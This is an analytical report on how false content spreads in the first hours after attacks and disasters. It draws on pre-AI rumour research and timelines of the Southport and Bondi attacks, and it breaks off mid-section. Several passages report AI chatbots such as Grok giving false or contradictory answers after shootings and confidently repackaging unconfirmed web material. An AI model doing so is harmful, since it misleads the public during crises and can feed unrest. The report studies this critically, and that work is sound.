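# Generative AI and false content in the first hours after a crisis

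## What happens to information in the first hours of a crisis

After a terrorist attack, a military strike or an earthquake, people go online for facts that nobody has confirmed yet, and false content often reaches them first. This was true long before generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, became available to anyone with a phone in about 2022. Some researchers and officials argue that the software mainly helps people with bad intentions publish false content sooner, before the facts are confirmed. Because this argument is about speed, testing it requires knowing who learns what, and when, in the hours after an event.

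### The information vacuum

An *information vacuum* is the period after an event in which the public wants a fact that no reliable source has yet confirmed. An event is a *breaking event* while its main facts remain uncertain. A landslide in an empty valley may leave many facts unknown, but it creates no information vacuum if hardly anybody wants to know them. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data* (2026) also uses this approach, drawing on social media and web searches to find periods when demand for information exceeds supply. It concludes that such periods may affect how much misinformation circulates. Its data cover the pandemic, which unfolded over months. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, instead defines the term by timing, applying it to the period of high uncertainty immediately after a disaster.

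The missing information differs from case to case. After the Southport stabbings in England in 2024, the public didn't know the suspect's name, which came out three days after the arrest, according to the BBC's *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots*. People lacked a picture when American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026.

### An invented attack, from minute 0 to hour 24

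Suppose a man with a knife attacks shoppers at a street market in an English town at two o'clock on a Saturday afternoon. The attack, the town and the times are fictional, but the police rules are real.

At the moment of an attack, the witnesses know more than anyone else. They know where it happened, roughly how many people are hurt and what the attacker looked like from where they stood, but not his name. The police control room takes its first calls a minute later. Under the College of Policing's *Initial response* (2026), guidance for forces in England and Wales, the supervisor sends officers and gets a structured report from the first to arrive, using the METHANE checklist. The checklist covers the location, the type of incident, the hazards, the access routes, the casualties and the emergency services needed, but not the attacker's identity.

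Suppose a witness to an attack posts a real but shaky clip at minute 4, with the attacker's face blurred. At minute 6, a man two hundred miles away claims without evidence that the attacker is an asylum seeker who arrived last month. At minute 10, someone else posts a two-year-old video of a stabbing abroad and captions it as today's. At minute 15, a user who wants to help runs the blurred frame through an AI "sharpening" tool and posts the result, a clear face that belongs to no real person. The platforms can count the views on all of these posts second by second, but view counts don't show which posts are true. A single post can reach millions within minutes, according to the College of Policing's *New standards for police communications published* (2026).

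Officers arrest the man at minute 20 and soon learn his name, but they will not publish it. Under the College of Policing's *Arrests, charges and judicial outcomes* (2026), communications officers can give an arrested person's gender, age and home town, the alleged offence, and whether the person is in custody. They normally release the name only once the person is charged, unless there is an exceptional reason such as a threat to life. If a reporter asks the police to confirm that a named person has been arrested, the prescribed answer is "we neither confirm nor deny", whether the name is right or wrong. In high-profile cases the police may add nationality or ethnicity, for example when false information is raising tension in the community. The Home Office is responsible for confirming immigration status, the subject of the minute-6 post.

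At minute 40 the force puts out a *holding line*, a short statement saying that there has been an attack and officers have arrested one man. The Society of Editors' *The Policing and Media Charter* (2026), an agreement between police and press bodies, commits press officers to releasing at least that much in a major incident. Newsrooms now have the holding line, a reporter on the way and dozens of clips whose locations they cannot yet identify. They can report the attack and the arrest, but cannot responsibly name the man.

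Around the end of the first hour, people start asking chatbots about the attack. A chatbot's training data stop before the attack, so it has to search the web, where it finds one police statement with few details and thousands of posts about an asylum seeker. *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes how chatbots tend to fill the gap with poor material and repackage it in a confident, personal form when they could have declined to answer. In 2025, only about 7 per cent of people surveyed across dozens of countries got news from AI (Michigan Public, 2025), though the share has probably grown since.

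Police release the man's age and home town at hour 3. Nine hours after the minute-6 post, a correction appears beneath it through Community Notes. Users of X write and rate these corrections, and the system displays one only after raters who usually disagree have found it helpful. Its writers can say only that no official source supports the claim. At hour 22 prosecutors charge the man, the police name him, and he turns out to have been born in the town. By hour 24 every newsroom has the name and a chatbot's search will find it, but people are still reposting the sharpened face.

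### Three times to measure

In this example the *time to the first falsehood* is six minutes. The *time to first fact*, which runs from the event until a reliable source confirms the fact people are asking for, depends on the question. Reliable sources answered "Has anyone been arrested?" after 40 minutes and "Who is he?" after 22 hours, so one attack can create several information vacuums of very different lengths. Reliable sources also make mistakes. After the Bondi Beach shooting in Sydney in December 2025, police and media outlets misidentified a local resident during the first six hours, according to Vision of Humanity's *Understanding misinformation after a terrorist attack*.

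The *time to correction* is the time from the false post until its readers see a correction, which here is nine hours. They can see one before anyone knows the facts, because "nobody has confirmed this" counts as a correction. Whether nine hours is slow depends on the *half-life of a post*, the time it takes to collect half of all the views it will ever get. Beaty (2025), citing other people's research in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, writes that the median half-life of engagement on viral posts can be under two hours. If the half-life is two hours and the views still to come halve every two hours, then after nine hours the post has had 1 − 2^(−9/2), or about 96 per cent, of its lifetime views, and the correction reaches only the last 4 per cent.

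### Three kinds of false content

The asylum-seeker post was a *plain-text rumour*, a false claim typed by a person with no fabricated evidence attached. The foreign stabbing video was *recycled content*, real footage or pictures from another event, presented as showing this one. The sharpened face was *synthetic content*, which covers text, images, audio and video made or substantially altered with generative AI. Full Fact's *Fake portraits of police officers killed in crash shared online* (2026) gives a simple example, a set of AI portraits that purported to show two officers who had just died on a road near Middlesbrough.

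Some posts combine an unconfirmed rumour with a fabricated image. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) examines an AI image of an old couple in their underwear among masked rioters. The image illustrated an unconfirmed rumour that rioters in Paris had robbed such a couple. It is hard to know how much the image helped the rumour spread, because the rumour could have spread without it.

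The shooting in Kraków, Poland, in November 2026 produced a similar mixture. From the first night, posts claimed that the gunman was a far-left activist. Raymond (2026), in *Debunked*, found that one widely shared collage combined AI-altered pictures with Facebook screenshots more than five years old. According to Wirtualne Media's *Lawina dezinformacji o zamachu w Krakowie* (2026), someone altered a real photograph of the attacker by adding a patch with three arrows, an anti-fascist symbol, to his jacket. Other images circulated as "AI-sharpened" photographs that supposedly revealed emblems on his clothes. NASK, a Polish state research institute that monitors false content online, explained that no tool can recover detail the camera never recorded, so a generative system fills the space with plausible letters, outlines and textures. NASK reported 4,795 items about the shooting to the platforms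 in four days. That figure combines manipulated material, conspiracy theories and claims about the attacker's views, so it does not show how much of the content involved AI.

### Who posts it

In this report, *misinformation* means false content, whatever the intent behind it, and *disinformation* means false content that someone spreads in order to deceive. The College of Policing's *Managing information disorder* (2026) uses *misinformation* only for falsehoods shared without intent to harm. Whether false content is disinformation depends on the poster's intent, which outsiders usually have to guess from who the poster is.

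States are often suspected of spreading false content in a crisis. During the war between Israel and Iran in 2025, both sides circulated AI-generated videos of missile strikes, according to Stockwell. But it is seldom easy to establish who is responsible. After the Kraków shooting, Polish analysts counted more than 2,000 accounts spreading false stories. A few dozen of them used Russian or had Cyrillic script or references to Russia in their profiles, which is weak evidence that a government was involved.

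Extremists and political activists want the event to fit a story they already tell. The Kraków collage spread in Ireland through the founder of a far-right party, whose Facebook post got more than 4,500 reshares. Raymond traced its claims to an X account that had made almost the same ones in Polish. Outside observers can rarely tell whether people who share such material believe it.

Others are motivated by money. *Engagement farming* means posting whatever draws views to earn revenue from them, and breaking events draw many views. Summers's *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* describes a Facebook page run from Sri Lanka that posed as an Australian news site and published AI images as photographs from the scene. After a car hit a crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, 40 per cent of the speculation that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker came from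 inauthentic accounts that seemed to be after revenue, according to Stockwell.

Many falsehoods come from well-meaning users. After a gunman killed the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of a suspect. Amateur detectives trying to help catch him ran the pictures through AI tools that changed the shape of his face and his shirt.

AI services also spread false information, though without the intent that would make it disinformation. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) records that Perplexity, Google's AI and Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave false and contradictory answers after the killing, including denials that the shooting had happened. The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* reported that Grok misidentified the man who disarmed a gunman at Bondi. Chatbots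 can also misidentify real footage. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok labelled old video from an airport in Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

### The speed claim in three parts

*AI Disinformation in Crisis Scenarios* (2026), a policy memo, claims that AI makes it easier to create a convincing false story, that malicious actors can therefore quickly flood the information space, and that this does the most damage during an emergency. Any one of these claims could be true while another is false.

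The *production claim* is that AI reduces the time it takes to make a fake. Timed tests can settle this by having people make the same kind of fake with and without AI, and having viewers judge whether the results are equally believable. A large saving at equal quality would support the claim, while refusals by the tools or hours of retouching would weaken it. Typing a rumour takes seconds and finding an old clip takes minutes, so AI saves time mainly on fabricated evidence that someone would otherwise have to stage or edit by hand. Faster production matters most when the information vacuum is short. If a forged photograph takes three hours by hand and three minutes with AI, then in the invented attack both versions would be ready before the suspect's name was released at 22 hours, but only the AI version would be ready before the news of the arrest.

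The *arrival claim* is that synthetic content reaches people before facts do. Supporting it would take timestamps and view counts showing that synthetic posts had already gathered a large audience when the first fact appeared; the existence of one such post would not be enough. The claim would be weaker if typed rumours and recycled clips had usually come first and taken most of the views, with AI pictures turning up later as illustration. Beaty reports that AI videos of giant waves filled social media within minutes of the Pacific tsunami alerts of July 2025, and that many drew millions of views before fact-checkers could respond. These videos came before any real picture of the waves, but after the official warning had reached people's phones. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) describes a synthetic image of an explosion near the Pentagon in May 2023, which drew official denials after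 coinciding with a brief dip in share prices. The fake came before the denials, though the timing does not prove that it moved the market.

The last claim, the *beneficiary claim*, is that most of the gain goes to bad actors. The evidence would support it if states, extremists and engagement farmers posted most of the synthetic content, weighted by views, and the same tools did little for police, reporters and fact-checkers. The claim would fail if sincere users and chatbots caused much of the harm, or if AI cut the time needed to correct false content as sharply as the time needed to make a fake. Counting fakes would miss some of the gain, because bad actors can benefit without posting any. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone can dismiss real evidence as fake, a benefit that legal scholars call the *liar's dividend*. The definition of "bad actors" also matters. The owner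 of a page that invents crash scenes for advertising money may not care whether anyone is deceived, and if such people turn out to post most of the synthetic content, the claim depends on whether they count as bad actors.

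## What rumour research found before generative AI

Judging whether AI has made false content faster requires knowing how fast it was before. Researchers timed it mostly on Twitter (renamed X in 2023), because they could download posts there with exact times attached. Their ideas about why rumours spread go back to the Second World War. In this literature, a *rumour* is a claim that circulates before anyone has confirmed it, and it may turn out to be true.

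### Importance times ambiguity

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied wartime rumours in the United States and in 1946 proposed what they called the basic law of rumour:

R ~ i × a

The amount of rumour in circulation (R) varies with the importance of the subject to the people concerned (i) times the ambiguity of the evidence about it (a). Because the two are multiplied, a subject produces no rumours if it is trivial, however ambiguous the evidence, or if a trusted source has already settled it, however important it is. Importance and ambiguity are both high after an attack with no named suspect.

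Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, describe a study of beliefs about American losses at Pearl Harbor. In one group of students, 69 per cent believed the losses were greater than officials admitted. Five days later, after President Roosevelt had given a speech on the subject, 46 per cent of a comparable group still believed it. The speech probably helped, but the surveys were of different groups, five days apart, so it may not have been the only cause.

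The Pearl Harbor study measured belief and did not test whether importance and ambiguity multiply. The formula never had much evidence behind it. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work on how people make predictions, not from data on rumours. Later researchers found importance hard to measure and complained that the formula left out emotion. Two studies, from 1977 and 1980, found that people more often passed on the rumours they thought least important. *How Idle Is Idle Talk?*, a review of a hundred years of rumour research, argues that the people talking often create the ambiguity themselves, which challenges the idea that rumour is a response to ambiguity that already exists.

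Neither importance (i) nor ambiguity (a) includes how easy it is to make a fake, so by this rule easily made fakes matter only if they change how ambiguous the evidence looks. One convincing forged photograph may reduce ambiguity by seeming to settle a question, while several contradictory ones will increase it, as will doubts about genuine pictures. The rule does not imply that rumours would start sooner.

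### Improvised news and collective sensemaking

The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani, in his 1966 book *Improvised News*, treated rumour as a substitute for news. When trusted channels supply less news than people want, because of censorship, broken telephone lines or officials who are still finding out what happened, people put together an account with each other from whatever they have. Someone who does not believe the police may go on improvising even after the police have published the missing information.

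Kate Starbird, who studies crisis rumours at the University of Washington, describes the same activity online as *collective sensemaking*, in which people share incomplete evidence about an uncertain event and suggest explanations to one another. *Rumors Have Rules* (Spiro and Starbird, 2023) combines this older research into a framework for assessing rumours. The framework covers the conditions around a rumour (such as uncertainty and trust in official information), features of the rumour itself (such as novelty and emotional charge), and the social network through which it spreads.

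If Shibutani was right, demand for news drives rumour, and people who want news badly enough will accept a typed sentence. Easier fabrication would then change what rumours look like more than how many there are, unless a flood of forgeries damaged trust in the news and led people to improvise more, and for longer. If rumour is sensemaking, fakes can do more harm, because people reason from pictures and clips, and a forged one can lead them to keep an explanation they would otherwise have dropped. The forger may mean no harm, as in the invented market attack, where the user who sharpened the blurred face was trying to contribute evidence.

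### Data voids

False content can also reach people through search engines. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) uses its title term for searches on which little or no reliable material exists. A search engine returns the best matches it can find, even if all of them are poor.

Their example of a breaking event is Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone searched for until a gunman attacked its church in November 2017. Twitter and Reddit users set out to link the town, and soon afterwards the gunman's name, with "Antifa", the loose anti-fascist movement, knowing that search engines had almost nothing good on the town or the gunman. They influenced the first page of results and got "Antifa" into the suggested searches, and journalists began asking whether the movement was involved. Within hours *Newsweek* ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media. Search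 pages cut the headline short, so readers saw the accusation without the attribution.

Assembly Fellowship (2020), a project that compared search trends, news coverage and Wikipedia edits, found that mainstream reporting quickly fills the voids around breaking news, while more obscure terms slowly collect bad material.

The best theoretical support for the speed claim is that anyone who wants to capture a new search term has to publish before newsrooms do, and software that writes pages on request removes most of the labour. But the people who targeted searches for Sutherland Springs typed their own posts and still needed only hours. Such software would let a smaller group do the same, perhaps a little earlier.

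### Boston, by the clock

Two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon at 2:49 p.m. on 15 April 2013. For *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (2014), Starbird, Maddock and colleagues collected about 10.6 million tweets over the next six days. They picked out three rumours that later proved false and sorted the tweets about each into misinformation, corrections and everything else.

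The first rumour grew out of a true report. At about 6:30 p.m. NBC News announced that an eight-year-old spectator had died. About 45 minutes later a Twitter user wrote that the child was a girl who had been running in the race. Six minutes after that, another user posted an unedited photograph of a girl in a running race and presented her as the victim. The first user had apparently misunderstood the news, but the researchers judged that the second knew the picture was false.

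That post drew only 33 retweets in the data, but other people retold the story in their own words and with their own links. In total, 90,668 tweets spread the rumour and 2,046 corrected it, a ratio of 44 to 1. Corrections peaked in roughly the same hour as the rumour but faded sooner.

The second case began on 18 April, when the FBI published pictures of two unnamed suspects at 5:10 p.m. At 7:39 p.m. a former classmate of Sunil Tripathi, a student who was still missing but had died weeks before the bombing, tweeted that Tripathi looked like one of them. For hours the rumour drew only one to three tweets a minute. Shortly before 3 a.m. some users claimed, falsely, that Boston police had named Tripathi over their radio, and the rumour jumped from 40 tweets per ten minutes to 4,690. The FBI and news outlets named the real suspects just before 6:40 a.m., which ended the rumour within a few hours.

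The false name therefore circulated for eleven hours before the true one did, but it reached a mass audience only in the last four. It spread widely when people attributed it to the police, without any new picture. Misinformation outnumbered corrections by 5 to 1, a far lower ratio than in the case of the girl, and corrections had begun to overtake it before the official announcement.

The third rumour held that the American government had staged the attack. Its supporters pointed to real photographs of two men with dark backpacks and gave a false account of who they were. This rumour was much smaller, with 3,793 tweets for it and 212 against, and the people correcting it mostly talked to each other. It came back after police had caught the surviving bomber, when the missing fact was already known, which fits the view that people can supply their own ambiguity.

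These figures are incomplete because collection began more than two and a half hours after the explosions, missing the earliest rumours, and Twitter's limits and several outages removed more data. Starbird and colleagues chose rumours they knew to be false, so their data cannot show how much of the overall conversation was false. The 44 to 1 ratio is not typical of every disaster. After the 2010 earthquake in Chile, other researchers found about one correcting tweet for each tweet supporting a false rumour. A further analysis, of four false rumours from Boston and Hurricane Sandy, found that 86 to 91 per cent of active users spread them, according to Security Magazine's *During Disasters, Active Twitter Users Likely to Spread Falsehoods*. That figure leaves out people who read a rumour, doubted it and posted nothing.

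### The fake pictures of Hurricane Sandy

The Boston rumours relied on text and on real photographs. Hurricane Sandy, which hit the east coast of the United States in late October 2012, also produced doctored ones. There is always demand for pictures in a disaster. During the 2011 floods in Queensland, Twitter users shared images and videos more than any other kind of content, official emergency information included, according to The Conversation's *How many fake Sandy pictures were really shared on social media?*

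In *Faking Sandy* (2013), Gupta, Lamba and colleagues searched 1.8 million tweets about Hurricane Sandy for links to eight pictures that journalists and bloggers had identified as fake. Two showed sharks, one of them in a flooded street, and another showed a stormy New York skyline. The team found 10,350 tweets linking to the fakes, about 0.6 per cent of the total.

About 86 per cent of those tweets were retweets, and 30 users accounted for 90 per cent of the retweeting. Only 11 per cent of the retweet links matched a follower link, so most people did not get the pictures from accounts they followed. The researchers infer that users came across the fakes through search and trending topics.

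The fake pictures were on Twitter for about 12 hours before they went viral, and then they spread widely within an hour. During those 12 hours, they lacked attention from a few well-placed accounts. Making the same pictures in seconds with AI might therefore only have lengthened the wait before they spread.

The 12-hour figure is only a rough guide. It comes from a single curve that combines all eight pictures and starts with the first tweet of any of them, so an individual picture may have begun spreading rapidly much sooner after its own first tweet. Journalists also list the fakes that succeed, so nobody knows how many others went unnoticed, or whether a faster supply would have produced more successful ones.

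### How long a rumour stayed open

To measure how long rumours took to resolve, Zubiaga and colleagues had journalists follow nine events in 2014 and 2015, including the siege of a Sydney café, the *Charlie Hebdo* shooting in Paris and the Germanwings plane crash. The journalists marked which widely shared tweets contained rumours and, where they could, the tweet that settled each rumour. In the sample of 330 conversations the team then analysed, 159 were about rumours that proved true, 68 about rumours that proved false and 103 about rumours that stayed unresolved.

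The median true rumour took about two hours to settle, and the median false one more than 14, probably because a single police statement can confirm that something happened, while showing that it did not happen usually takes longer. The real delays may have been longer, because the journalists found a tweet that settled the rumour for only 129 of the 227 rumours with a known outcome. Some of the others were settled outside Twitter or after the collection had stopped. The sample also includes a few stories that were not emergencies, such as a rumoured secret concert by Prince in Toronto.

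Tweets about an unresolved rumour got a burst of retweets in their first minutes, but the burst faded in less than 20 minutes. The median correction delay of 14 hours was more than forty times as long, so a correction at that point came far too late for the first readers of any one post. But a rumour can outlast a single post, because it consists of many posts and each new one starts its own burst. The false story of the girl runner had more than 3,000 distinct versions over several days, so a late correction could still reach people who were about to see the claim for the first time.

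Users tended to support rumours that were still unresolved, whether or not these later proved true. Accounts with a high ratio of followers to accounts followed, most of them news organisations, did so more than others. In the median false rumour, before it was resolved, about 89 per cent of the tweets that engaged with the claim included something to back up what they said, such as a link, quotation, picture or argument. People were already finding plenty of false evidence before generative AI, though AI can improve its quality.

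In *Hoaxy*, Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2016) found a similar delay using a very different method. Over about three months from October 2015, they collected tweets linking to 71 sites that published fake news and to six fact-checking sites. They plotted the volume of each over time, then shifted one curve against the other an hour at a time to find where the rises and falls matched best. The best match came when the fact-checking curve lagged by 13 hours, and they give 10 to 20 hours as the typical range.

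The 13-hour and 14-hour figures measure different things. Shao and colleagues compared total volumes rather than pairing each claim with its correction, and most of their material was unrelated to breaking events. Neither study measured the time to correction as a reader would experience it, and both predate Community Notes, which has its own delays. Some corrections are much faster: Shao and colleagues mention that during Hurricane Sandy, a false report that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded was corrected in under an hour, presumably because someone could go and check.

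### Do lies outrun the truth?

The popular belief that false news spreads faster than true news rests largely on one 2018 study, *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral. It examined about 126,000 *cascades* on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, where a cascade is one original tweet and all its retweets. To find them, the researchers took claims that six fact-checking organisations had rated, looked for replies that linked to those ratings, and traced each reply to the tweet it answered.

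Vosoughi and colleagues found that true claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000, whereas the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. Users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet a false claim, even after the researchers allowed for the age, activity and following of the account that posted it. Automated accounts sped up true and false claims about equally, so they do not explain the difference. Novelty might explain it, because the false claims differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, but the researchers do not call this the cause.

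Here, "true" refers only to claims that were doubtful enough for a fact-checker to investigate and turned out to be right. A police statement that nobody questions would not normally be in the sample. Poynter (2018), which covers journalism and fact-checking, pointed out that most news reports had left out this condition and written simply about truth and falsehood. Vosoughi and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They had students check another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and got nearly identical results. But software had selected those cascades because they looked like rumours, so they still provide little evidence about ordinary reporting. *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) used a different kind of data and found that false stories on mainstream news sites did not attract more engagement than true ones.

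Applying these results to crises raises two further problems. Vosoughi and colleagues found the strongest effects in false political news, and weaker ones in false news about terrorism and natural disasters. The more fundamental problem is that the factor of six comes from true and false claims that were already in circulation. During an information vacuum, the true answer has not been published, so the false one spreads without competition. The factor therefore cannot be used to estimate how far a rumour will spread before the police release a name.

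Some data point the other way. An earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook found that true ones got more shares per rumour, a result that Vosoughi and colleagues mention but discount because the sample was smaller and older. Zubiaga and colleagues found that, among rumours not yet resolved, those that later proved true got more retweets. In the data behind *Network Inference from a Mixture of Diffusion Models for Fake News Mitigation* (2020), the average gap between posts was longer in fake cascades than in true ones, so the fakes spread more slowly. I would not average these results, since each sample defines a rumour differently, but together they rule out a general law that false rumours spread faster or more widely than true ones.

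Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* describes a reanalysis in which Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size. True and false stories that each reached, say, 100 people had spread in much the same pattern. The remaining difference was that false stories were more likely to reach that size, because each person who saw one was more likely to pass it on. The reanalysis does not refute the 2018 study, though some readers thought it did. In *I Shared Fake News About a Fake-News Study*, published in *The Atlantic*, Engber (2022) admitted to having passed on this misreading.

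Small differences in that willingness can greatly change how many people share a story. If each person who shares it prompts, on average, 0.8 others to do so, the expected size of the cascade is 1/(1 − 0.8), or five people. If the average rises to 0.9, the expected size doubles to ten. If a synthetic picture makes a rumour slightly more tempting to share, it could therefore enlarge the audience considerably without reaching anyone sooner, so this effect would be separate from the claimed effect on speed.

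### The baseline for AI

Before generative AI, a user could find an old photograph and attach it to a rumour as false evidence in six minutes, so AI can save little time there. Doctored pictures such as the Sandy sharks take more work. But faster forgery supports the claim that AI makes false content arrive earlier only if the fakes also reach people sooner, and the Sandy fakes were apparently ready half a day before they reached an audience.

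Corrections were often slow before generative AI, so a long delay proves nothing about AI either. Fact-checkers who take ten hours to expose a synthetic video are still faster than the median for false rumours in 2014 and 2015. False content can also do serious damage without a fabricated image. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a one-sentence claim that an explosion had injured Barack Obama. Vosoughi and colleagues cite an estimate that the post wiped out $130 billion in stock value.

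These numbers come from Twitter between 2006 and 2017, before X began paying users for popular posts and before short video filled many people's feeds. Rumours may travel faster today for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison between 2013 and 2026 would count the effects of platform changes as effects of AI. A fair test of the arrival claim has to compare posts about the same event on the same platform.

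## Timelines of attacks where the missing fact was a name

After an attack, people want to know who did it, and sometimes who stopped it. Anyone can type a false name in seconds, so generative AI should do less to make false names appear sooner than to make them believable, by supplying a photograph, a news report or an interview. We can test this inference on a handful of recent attacks for which reporters and researchers have compared the times of false posts and police statements. Many of the times are still unknown, and, as with the Hurricane Sandy pictures, falsehoods that failed to spread are mostly missing from the record.

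### Southport, hour by hour

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England, and killed three girls. The attack began at 11:47, according to a UK parliamentary committee's report about social media and the riots that followed. Most of the later times come from the BBC's *How a deleted LinkedIn post was weaponised and seen by millions*.

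Just after 13:00 police said that armed officers had detained a male and seized a knife. They published nothing about who he was for the next four hours. About three hours after the attack, a local man wrote on LinkedIn that a migrant had stabbed the children, and implied that his family had been at the scene. His children had gone to the class but left because it was full. He told the BBC that he had only posted what other people had told him.

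Only a few hundred people saw his post before LinkedIn took it down. But within an hour, an X account that campaigned for mass deportations had published a screenshot of it. At 16:23 a news site based in India shared the story as "confirmed", in a post that drew more than half a million views. Thirteen minutes later a political activist announced that he had checked the LinkedIn post and found it authentic. A real man had written it, but that did not confirm what it said. People on X eventually viewed the screenshot more than three million times.

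At 16:49 a false name for the suspect, "Ali Al-Shakati", appeared on X beside the screenshot. The user who posted it says she copied it from an earlier post, since deleted, so the name may have appeared before then. *From rumours to riots* (2024), by ISD, a think tank that studies extremism, describes what seems to be the same post, which also said that the suspect was on an "MI6 watch list", was a patient of Liverpool's mental health services and had arrived by boat the year before. MI6 is the foreign intelligence service, and a watch list of this kind would belong to MI5, the domestic one.

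Police released the first facts about the suspect at 17:25, when they said he was 17 and came from Banks, a nearby village. Nearly two hours later, about two and a half hours after the name appeared, they added that he was born in Cardiff, which contradicted the story about the boat. But police did not say that the name was wrong until midday on 30 July, 19 hours after it appeared. By 15:00 that day, more than 18,000 accounts on X had mentioned the name, over 30,000 times in all.

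The police knew who they had arrested after the Southport attack, but the law barred them from naming a suspect under 18, and a judge lifted the restriction only on 1 August. Logically Facts' *No, the Southport attack suspect was not an illegal immigrant* quotes the judge's reasoning that the suspect would turn 18 in six days and that continued silence allowed "others to spread misinformation, in a vacuum". The vacuum lasted three days for legal reasons, so faster verification would not have shortened it.

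According to the MPs' report, false or unfounded claims about the attacker received 155 million impressions on X between 29 July and 9 August. Each appearance of a post on a screen counts as one impression, so a single user can account for dozens. The report also gives two weaker figures. The first is that the false name "was seen 420,000 times" across social media, but one post repeating the name, by the actor and politician Laurence Fox at 17:09, drew 500,000 views, so the 420,000 is more likely a count of mentions. The second, a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion, is the sum of the follower counts of every account that used the name, whether or not those followers saw it.

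Some of this audience came from the platforms' recommendations. X listed the name among its trending topics, and TikTok offered it as a suggested search. TikTok told the MPs that it had removed the suggestion on the evening the name appeared. But ISD has a screenshot of the suggestion from about nine hours after the police denial, which would be the following evening.

### The website that used AI

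The false name became one of the most damaging British rumours in years. Several accounts trace it to Channel3Now, a website that ran largely on AI and presented itself as an American news outlet. GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, writes that the speculation about the attacker's identity originated there. Logically Facts found no earlier instance, and Stockwell also treats the site as the original publisher.

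The times suggest the opposite. The Independent puts the site's post on X at 17:51, an hour after the name had appeared there. AAP FactCheck's *Southport stabbing falsehoods spread on social media* quotes the caption, which said that Merseyside Police had confirmed the arrest of a 17-year-old asylum seeker of that name. Police did not release the suspect's age until 17:25, so the article was probably written in the 26 minutes before the post. It combined the correct age from the police with a false name from X.

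That mixture is one reason people suspected AI. An analyst cited in the MPs' report thought the site was probably using generative AI to collect material from social media and news reports, which would let bad data through. Research published in 2026 and covered in The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* broadly supports this. It found that the owners had set up the site through a service that advertised AI-written content as a source of passive income, and that AI repackaged articles to make them look more credible. ABC News' *Online misinformation is fueling tensions over the Southport stabbing attack* had already described some of the site's stories as "possibly AI-generated".

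None of this proves that AI wrote the Southport article, and 26 minutes is plenty of time for a person to paste a name into a police statement. AI may have contributed indirectly, because it lets a very small operation cover violent incidents in several countries at once and have a story ready whenever one becomes news.

Channel3Now made the rumour look like journalism. Its post drew nearly two million views before it disappeared, and other large accounts cited it, including one with 2.8 million followers. Someone claiming to manage the site later called the false name an error. When ITV News (2024) confronted the site's suspected operator at his home in Pakistan, he denied responsibility for the violence, and the site went offline within hours. The MPs also heard that the site's activity resembled Russian methods of passing false stories through obscure outlets, but the evidence for a commercial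 motive is stronger.

### The AI pictures and songs of Southport

*Technology Evolves the Tactics* (Stevenson, 2025) reports that an X account called Europe Invasion shared an AI-generated image less than three hours after the murders, and so before 14:47. This is the earliest piece of synthetic content with a reported time. The image showed men in traditional Muslim dress with knives outside the Houses of Parliament, beside a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. The post drew about 900,000 views.

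The AI image therefore appeared before the rumour had grown large, at least two hours before the earliest timed appearance of the false name and possibly before the LinkedIn post. It is unknown whether the image also came before the first written claim that the attacker was a migrant or a Muslim, since the MPs' timeline records relevant social media activity from 13:49.

The image was closer to a political poster than to evidence, and it expressed a view the account already held. It showed Parliament, which is in London, so nobody could have mistaken the scene for a dance class in Southport. ISD found that an account whose handle alleges an invasion of Europe, very probably the same one, also posted the false name and had drawn more than a million views with it by 31 July. On those figures, the typed claim got at least as many views as the picture, although the two counts may come from different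 dates.

Most of the other synthetic items with a known purpose come from the protests and riots, and their exact times are unknown. Somebody used the AI music generator Suno to make "Southport Saga", a song with a line about hunting people down. A Facebook group advertised a rally in Middlesbrough with an AI picture of a large crowd at the war memorial. A new TikTok account posted AI-made protest posters that reached 57,000 views, and the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism said networks of automated accounts helped them get there. These items urged people to act on a story they had already heard about the attacker.

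LSE's short explanatory video *How fake AI images sparked the Southport riots* (2025) gives AI a larger role in its title than the timeline supports. An AI image was among the earliest inflammatory posts, and AI posters advertised the gatherings, but the LinkedIn screenshot had more than three times as many views as the Europe Invasion image. Organisers set up the Telegram group behind the first protest about six hours after the stabbings, when the false name was already circulating. The false claims about the suspect's identity and asylum status, which needed only text, were "plausibly connected" to some of the violence, according to Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation.

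### Bondi Beach and the invented hero

At 18:40 on Sunday 14 December 2025, a father and son opened fire on a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed 15 people. The public wanted to know the names of the gunmen and of a bystander seen in a widely shared video wrestling a gun away from one of them.

According to EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack*, Australians were searching for the younger gunman's name in large numbers by about 20:00, 80 minutes after the shooting began. The name was correct, but users looked it up on Facebook, found another man in Sydney who shared it, and circulated his picture as the gunman's. DW's *Fake news spreads after Bondi Beach shooting* (2025) traced the picture to a Facebook post from 2019. Other users misread the time zones on genuine charts of Google searches and claimed that interest in the name had spiked before the attack, which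 would mean that somebody had planned it as a hoax. Posts making this claim used no AI and drew millions of views.

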